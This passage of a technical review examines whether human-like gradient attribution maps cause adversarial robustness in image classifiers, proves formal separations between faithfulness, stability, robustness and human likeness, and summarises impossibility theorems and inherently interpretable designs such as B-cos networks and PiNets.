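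The intact maps had other advantages over the scrambled ones. Noack and colleagues tuned the training settings for intact maps from the robust network, then used the same settings for the scrambled maps. The intact maps may also have passed on the robust network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to their appearance. Ganz and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for the causal question because the methods depend on earlier adversarial training. Scrambling also destroys smoothness as well as meaning. An intact map from a different photograph would be a better control because it would be equally smooth but wrong for the image.

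Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained for short gradients and human-like gradients separately. They used a transformer on the full ImageNet dataset, with per-pixel attacks of up to 4/255. The last column shows how strongly large gradient values coincide with the edges in the photograph, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Correlation with edges |
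|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84% | 0% | −0.45 |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 78% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77% | 56% | 0.56 |
| Reward for gradients that match edges | 77% | 35% | 0.61 |

The length penalty measured the gradient's length as the sum of its absolute values and did not refer to the picture. It still produced most of the adversarially trained network's robustness, and gradients that followed edges as closely as that network's did. This is the best evidence that human-like gradients and robustness have a common cause. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* adds that adversarial training itself lowers the same sum. Earlier researchers may have underrated length penalties because they used ReLU networks. In a ResNet-50, the penalty gave 7% accuracy under attack with ReLU and 30% with a smooth activation.

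The reward for matching edges had no length term, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. Their results cast doubt on this. The network whose gradients correlated most with edges was much less robust than the two with slightly lower correlations. When they rewarded only the gradient's absolute values for matching edges, the resulting maps looked like the image, but the network was not robust because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels.

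Such flips could matter because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. If two neighbours both have the value 0.5, the gradient (1, 1) adds 1 to the inner product with the image, while (1, −1), which has the same length, adds 0. A gradient full of flips must therefore be longer to produce the same score. The successful reward used an edge map without negative values, which discourages flips, so smoothness may explain much of its benefit.

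| Study | Meaningless target as control | Comparison with a length penalty | Gradient length of aligned networks | Attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues | No | No | Not reported | Yes |
| Ganz and colleagues | No | No | Not reported | Yes |
| Noack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Reported | No |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | No | Yes | Not reported | Yes |

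The gradient's direction probably has some effect of its own on robustness, given the results of Noack and colleagues under stronger attacks. But no study has yet compared human-like targets with equally smooth wrong targets while keeping the gradient's length relative to the logit gap fixed. The claim that human-likeness itself causes robustness is therefore still unproven.

### Seeing what people see and reasoning as they do

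Ganz and colleagues motivate their hypothesis by comparing networks with people, who can describe which changes to an image would change their answer. But the measures in this field test only likeness to what people see, not how people get from that to an answer. LPIPS measures visual similarity, object boxes show whether a map covers the right place, and visual inspection shows whether a picture is recognisable.

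Suppose a network tells the time from photographs of clocks, and its attribution map marks both hands, as a person would. A network that confuses the hour hand with the minute hand could have the same map, and so could one that has memorised thousands of clock faces. To test whether the network reasons like a person, researchers would have to move each hand separately and check whether the network's answers change as a person's would.

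### Better-looking maps and better evidence

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested whether training for plausible maps changes the evidence a network uses in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). They studied explanation-guided learning, in which people mark the relevant part of each training image. The task was to recognise clothing from Fashion-MNIST pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The training images also had a shortcut, either a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image, which matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the main test the shortcut was random, so networks that relied on it lost accuracy.

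Some of the training methods penalised attribution outside the clothing or matched the attribution map to the clothing's shape. Others changed the training images, for example by adding images of the clothing alone.

| Type of training | Largest average gain in accuracy with random shortcuts | Effect on the share of attribution inside the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the attribution map | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points higher on average |
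| Acts on the images | 4.8 points | Modest or inconsistent |

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested what the networks relied on by showing them only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone most consistently shifted a ResNet-18 towards relying on the clothing when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly matching background. It worked less well for colour casts, because the clothing keeps its tint when cut out. Results for a vision transformer were similar. More plausible maps therefore did not imply less reliance on shortcuts, or vice versa.

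The accuracy gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test. This does not explain the difference between the two types of training, since they chose the strength of both in the same way.

Robustness in this study means resistance to a misleading shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues did not attack the networks with small perturbations. A network that ignores the coloured square may still be easy to fool that way, so their results do not contradict those of Ganz and colleagues. They also trained with marked regions, which specify only where the attribution should lie, while Ganz and colleagues specified a direction of change for every class.

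Faithfulness did not reliably improve with either property. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, training on the clothing alone made the ResNet-18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but all six attribution methods scored lower on a faithfulness test that removes pixels in order of importance. When the corner square was correlated with the label just as strongly, combining methods shifted both the maps and the network's reliance towards the clothing, but faithfulness scores fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted more than the network's reliance had. The original maps could be more faithful even though they marked the square, because the original network was using it.

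## Whether faithfulness, robustness and human likeness can be separated formally

Dembinsky and colleagues tested particular networks, so a better training method might still achieve plausible maps, faithfulness and less reliance on shortcuts at once. Formal definitions allow a stricter test, because constructing one case where one property holds and another fails proves that the first does not imply the second without extra assumptions.

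### What each property depends on

Let f(x) be a model's score for a class, and φ(f, x) the attribution vector that a method produces for it.

| Property | Definition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Distance from x to the nearest input with a different label | Model, input |
| Attribution stability | Largest ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖ for y within ε of x (lower is more stable) | Method, model, input |
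| Faithfulness | How closely φ(f, x) matches q(f, x), a chosen fact about how the output depends on each feature | Method, model, input, choice of q |
| Human likeness | How closely φ(f, x) matches h(x), a reference that comes from people | Method, model, input, outside reference |

Measuring faithfulness requires first choosing q, the quantity the attribution is meant to report. The plain gradient is faithful by definition if q is the effect of a tiny change to each feature, but it may be badly wrong if q is the effect of setting a feature to zero.

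The reference h might be an annotator's outline of a bird. Replacing the annotator can change human likeness but none of the other properties. Replacing the attribution method φ can change every property except adversarial robustness, which does not involve φ.

### Cases that separate the properties

An attribution method can simply return its input, φ(f, x) = x. Its map of a bird photograph is easy to recognise because it is the photograph, and it is stable because moving the input by ε moves the map by exactly ε. But the map is the same for every model, including one whose output does not depend on the bird.

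Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, express this failure in terms of sets of models. An explanation is trivial if every model that fits the prediction also fits the explanation. A copy of the input is trivial, and so is an explanation that repeats the output f(x), even though Günther and colleagues call that one perfectly faithful. Faithfulness alone therefore does not make an explanation useful.

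A linear score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b with random weights w has a gradient that is faithful and robust but not human-like. The gradient w is faithful because any change v to the input, however large, changes the score by exactly ⟨w, v⟩. It is robust because it is the same at every input. However, it looks like random noise, and nobody would find it meaningful.

The bias b can make the prediction at x robust or fragile without altering the gradient.

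The function max(x₁, x₂) shows that a gradient attribution can be faithful without being stable. Its gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the nearby inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). If the label changes when the function reaches 0, both inputs are about 1.41 from the decision boundary, which is about 100 times the distance between them.

| Case | Robust | Stable | Faithful | Human-like |
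|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input, any model | Yes or no | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient of a linear score with random weights | Yes or no, depending on b | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.99) | Yes | No | Yes, for tiny changes | Depends on h |

These cases separate the definitions, but they don't require the classifier to be accurate. Choosing a bias to make one input robust would usually make a classifier much less accurate on others. The properties might therefore be related in accurate networks, even though they aren't in arbitrary functions.

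### What completeness ties together

Some ties follow from the axioms of an attribution method. With a complete method and a fixed baseline x′, the scores at any input x sum to f(x) − f(x′). Subtracting the sums at two inputs, x and y, cancels the baseline's output:

f(x) − f(y) = Σⱼ [φⱼ(f, x) − φⱼ(f, y)]

By the triangle inequality, the change in output is at most the summed change in attribution:

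|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ Σⱼ |φⱼ(f, x) − φⱼ(f, y)|

Singh and colleagues use this inequality to connect adversarial robustness with attribution stability. Let f be the predicted class's logit minus another class's. If f is 10 at x, it must fall to 0 before the model can predict the other class, so the attribution scores must change by at least 10 in total. If the total change stays below the logit difference at x for every other class and every perturbation up to length ε, no such perturbation can change the prediction.

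The inequality does not cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient does not satisfy completeness. A linear classifier's label can flip while its gradient map stays the same.

Even for complete methods, the inequality is loose for high-dimensional inputs because the sum runs over every feature. For an image with 150,528 values, a logit difference can fall by 10 while each score changes by only 0.00007, which puts the two maps a Euclidean distance of about 0.026 apart. A map can therefore look almost the same even though the label has flipped.

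The attribution can also change a lot while the output stays the same. In the classifier with weights (0.4, 0.3), the inputs (3, 4) and (0, 8) both give an output of 2.4, but gradient times input gives the scores (1.2, 1.2) for the first and (0, 2.4) for the second.

Completeness can also make a map resemble its input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study complete methods that meet two further axioms. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of models to equal the sum of their scores. For smooth models, all such methods have the form

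φ(f, x) = ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With a baseline of zero, the main term is gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that the known faults of gradient times input, such as behaving like an edge detector, may therefore carry over to the whole group.

For d features with values between 0 and 1, the remainder provably has a length of at most ½LdM, where M is the largest size of the model's Hessian and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's output changes slightly. The remainder is zero for a linear model. For an image with 150,528 values and L = 1, however, the bound is below 1 only if M is under about 0.00001.

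Integrated Gradients does not satisfy the assumption about L. Adding ε sin(m(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its output by at most ε, but with a baseline of (0, 0) it changes the two scores at (1, 1) by εm in opposite directions, and m can be arbitrarily large. A direct calculation still gives a much tighter bound of ½M√d on the remainder for Integrated Gradients.

### Two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour

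Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but users often want to know what happens near the input. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot reliably answer such questions. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which features can be added.

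Linearity is weaker here than in the previous theorem. It requires only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its function would get alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two behaviours, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the user correctly rejects it. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both. The theorem states that no rule based on the attribution has a better total than guessing:

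specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

The proof constructs two models with equal attributions. With a single feature, every complete method gives the score f(x) − f(x′), so the score depends on the output at only two points. Suppose the input is 0, the baseline is 1, and the user wants to know how the output behaves within 0.5 of the input:

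| Output within 0.5 of the input | Slope from 0.5 to 1 | Output at the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (rising) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −x (falling) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x (rising) | −5 | −2 | 2 |
| x (rising) | 3 | 2 | −2 |

The rising and falling models in the top two rows have the same attribution, so the user must treat them alike. If the user rejects the first hypothesis with probability p when the score is 0, specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p, so their sum is at most 1. Conversely, the models in the bottom two rows behave identically near the input but have opposite attributions. Linearity extends the construction to many features, one at a time.

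Limiting the model's steepness does not necessarily help. No slope in the top two rows exceeds 1 in size, so the counterexample still holds under a limit of 1. If the baseline were at 0.6, the same limit would rule it out, because the rising model's score would have to lie between −0.6 and −0.4, and the falling model's between 0.4 and 0.6.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not make attribution scores a reliable guide to a model's local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms.

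### When a gradient is informative

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast these methods with the plain gradient, which does not depend on a baseline. Suppose a user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ changes a model's output by at most ½δε or by more than δε. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient distinguishes the two cases perfectly if δ is small enough.

In their proof, δ depends on the model, and no single δ works for every differentiable model. A function can have zero gradient at x, just as a constant function does, and still rise steeply just beyond x.

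If curvature is limited so that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, any δ up to ε/(2β) is small enough. For ε = 0.1 and β = 5, the gradient is reliable for changes of up to 0.01.

Günther and colleagues prove a similar result. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the explained prediction alone would allow. Gradients are then uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. They are uninformative even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because a small ripple can give the gradient any value at one point.

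Limiting the gradient's length guarantees some robustness but not faithfulness. If the length never exceeds s, the decision boundary is at least |f(x)|/s from x, but the gradient at x may still give no information about the function nearby. To make the gradient informative, the model also needs low curvature, meaning that the gradient changes slowly, and the two limits together are enough. Adversarially trained networks tend to have low curvature.

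Günther and colleagues mention a possible connection to the clearer gradients of robust image classifiers but leave it for future work. Their proofs concern tabular data, and their standard for "informative" is low, since an explanation only has to rule out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood.

SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when their depth is limited. It can also become uninformative when the data lie on a manifold, because its scores depend on the model's outputs away from the data.

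### Whether the worst cases occur in trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for the worst case over a rich class of models, but training may produce only well-behaved ones. They accept that structure learned from the data could help attribution methods in practice, and they test this in two ways.

One test averages over the models ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, but every complete method gives the score 0.36a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens for about 31% of the models. The sign of the attribution therefore gives the wrong direction almost a third of the time, even though the models are only quadratic.

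The other test uses real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data, such as credit applications and measurements of wine, and three were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked how well the attribution scores answered two questions:

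| Question | Correct answer | Rule based on the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Should the user raise or lower this feature? | Direction with the higher average output | Raise it if the score exceeds a threshold |
| Is the output sensitive to this feature? | Yes, if the output varies more than it does for 80% of comparison cases | Yes, if the score's size exceeds a threshold |

Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On image data, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so their gradients described their behaviour over a wider neighbourhood of the input.

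These results are good evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. The image results are harder to interpret because they concern single pixels, ten per image. Changing one pixel hardly affects a network's output, and when the researchers tried smaller changes, rounding hid the effect completely. An attribution map could rank single pixels badly but still mark the right region.

Scoring groups of features instead of single features may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups.

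Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. If the output changes by at least 0.01 somewhere and its slope is at most 1, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, so enough random trials will find the change. The stretch is longer for a less steep model, which therefore needs fewer trials. But the number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, they calculate that detecting a 1% change in output with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 evaluations.

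### Advice that has to jump

Another conflict arises when an attribution is supposed to tell people what to change. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can achieve their goal by changing their features within a limited distance, its attribution vector points towards a change that achieves it. Continuity only rules out sudden jumps in the attributions, so a recourse-sensitive method can't meet any stricter stability requirement for these models either.

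Their example is the function x², which a person wants to raise by 0.5 by moving x by at most 1. Moving right works from any x of at least −0.25, and moving left works from any x up to 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. A continuous attribution must equal zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though both directions work. SmoothGrad's attribution is 2x, which fails only at x = 0.

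A method that avoids failing at even one point must change its output abruptly between some nearby inputs. Fokkema and colleagues show this with a model that rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so people at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) get opposite advice.

The centre is also the point inside the circle farthest from the boundary, so the most robust rejection has the least stable explanation. Adversarial robustness therefore does not guarantee stable advice.

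The conflict disappears if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the set. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves continuously as the original input changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few neural networks would. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning every direction that works instead of choosing one. If a single direction is necessary, they would prioritize recourse over continuity.

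### Rankings that change after retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can be "faithful, stable, and complete" under collinearity, which means strong correlation between features. The theorem sounds as if it settles the question of separation, but its terms have unusual meanings:

| Term | Meaning in the theorem | What the theorem does not address |
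|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The ranking follows a trained model's importance scores | Whether those scores describe the model correctly |
| Stable | The ranking is the same for every model that training might produce | Whether an attribution changes when the input changes |
| Complete | The ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties | Whether the scores sum to the output |

The importance scores also describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, not one decision.

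The proof is short. Suppose income and debt are strongly correlated, and a lender trains the same kind of model twice with different random seeds. One model gives income the higher score, and the other gives debt the higher score. A ranking without ties must place one above the other, so using the same ranking for both models contradicts the scores of one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

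The theorem requires two models that rank the features in opposite orders, and correlation alone does not guarantee that such a pair exists. For example, a training procedure without randomness might always produce the same model. But if two features play the same role in the data and training treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher, so two training runs disagree half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

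Their remedy is to average the scores over about 25 models and allow ties. The average shows what such models tend to learn from the data, but it may not match the model the lender uses. An applicant who wants to know why that model refused a loan needs that model's scores, even if retraining would change them.

### Models that compute their output from the attribution

All these methods compute an attribution for a finished model. Some researchers instead build models whose attributions are part of the computation.

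Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace each linear unit of a network with a B-cos unit:

B-cos(x; w) = ⟨x, ŵ⟩ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector rescaled to length 1. With B = 1 the unit is an ordinary linear unit, and a larger B weakens its response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. For the input (3, 4) and B = 2, the weights (0.8, 0.6) give 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.6, while the weights (1, 0) give 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The output cannot exceed the length of the input, which is 5 here, and reaches it only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training for high scores on the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns found in that class.

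Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. Each input value's attribution for a class is that value times the matching entry in the class's row of W(x). The network has no biases, so these attributions sum to the network's output for that class.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies above 80% on ImageNet. The built-in attribution maps outperformed other methods on every architecture tested. *B-cosification* (2024) converts existing networks by fine-tuning them, and *B-cos LM* (2025) extends the approach to language models. The image networks represent each colour value together with its complement, such as 0.2 and 0.8, so a black pixel is not all zeros.

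An attribution can sum exactly to a model's output without being faithful. Any model's output can be written as W(x)x by setting W(x) = f(x) · x / ‖x‖², with x written as a row vector. Each pixel's share of the output is then proportional to its squared value, so the map shows the input and contains no information about the model beyond f(x). ReLU networks without biases have a more natural exact form, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that their weights do not generally align with the input as B-cos weights do. A B-cos network's matrices come from its own computation, so its scores better explain how it reached the output.

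Even so, the scores do not show how the output would change if the input changed. For the unit with weights (1, 0) and the input (3, 4), the scores are (1.8, 0). Raising the second feature from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.54, even though that feature's score is 0, because the input now points further away from the weights. The gradient, (0.98, −0.29), shows this effect in its negative second component. The theorem that equates linearized robustness with binarized alignment in bias-free networks also uses the gradient, so a close match between the built-in weights and the image does not guarantee robustness.

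Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, want the explanation to come immediately before the prediction. Their networks, called PiNets, compute a coefficient πⱼ(x) for each understandable feature zⱼ, such as a pixel, and then add up the products:

prediction = a + Σⱼ πⱼ(x) zⱼ

They call such an explanation aligned because the model builds its prediction directly from it. This meaning of "aligned" is unrelated to input alignment. B-cos networks do not meet their standard, because W(x) appears only after the layers are multiplied together.

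Lobet and Chiaromonte's experiments show that an aligned explanation can still be meaningless to people. They trained PiNets to detect triangles in simple pictures where the correct pixels were known. In a PiNet, the decoder is the part of the network that produces the coefficients. A version with a basic decoder that had no spatial structure classified the pictures accurately, but its maps located triangles little better than chance. With a decoder designed for images, the maps matched the triangles much better. Showing the network the correct pixels for just 25 training pictures improved the maps further.

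The coefficients come from a neural network, so they can depend on features that the map does not highlight. Consider the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). One PiNet can use x₂ as the coefficient of x₁, which gives the scores 1 and 0. Another can use x₁ as the coefficient of x₂, which gives 0 and 1. Both maps are aligned, and the models give the same output for every input. This violates implementation invariance, an axiom listed by Sarpong and Commey that requires models with identical outputs to get identical attributions. One could argue that the maps should differ because the models calculate the output differently, but neither map shows that changing the feature with a score of 0 would change the prediction.

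Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise a version of this problem, in which a map might mark only the cat while its coefficients depend on the litter box beside it. To check for this, they run the network again on only what the map highlights. Penalising differences between the original and new coefficients made predictions hold up much better in this test.

Built-in attributions thus show how the model calculates its output, but they may not show how changing a feature would affect that output. B-cos units encourage maps that resemble the input, and PiNets need a suitable decoder to produce meaningful maps. Neither design limits how fast the attribution changes between neighbouring inputs or how close an input may be to the decision boundary. Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation "robust" if it persists when context is removed, and they leave adversarial changes to future work.
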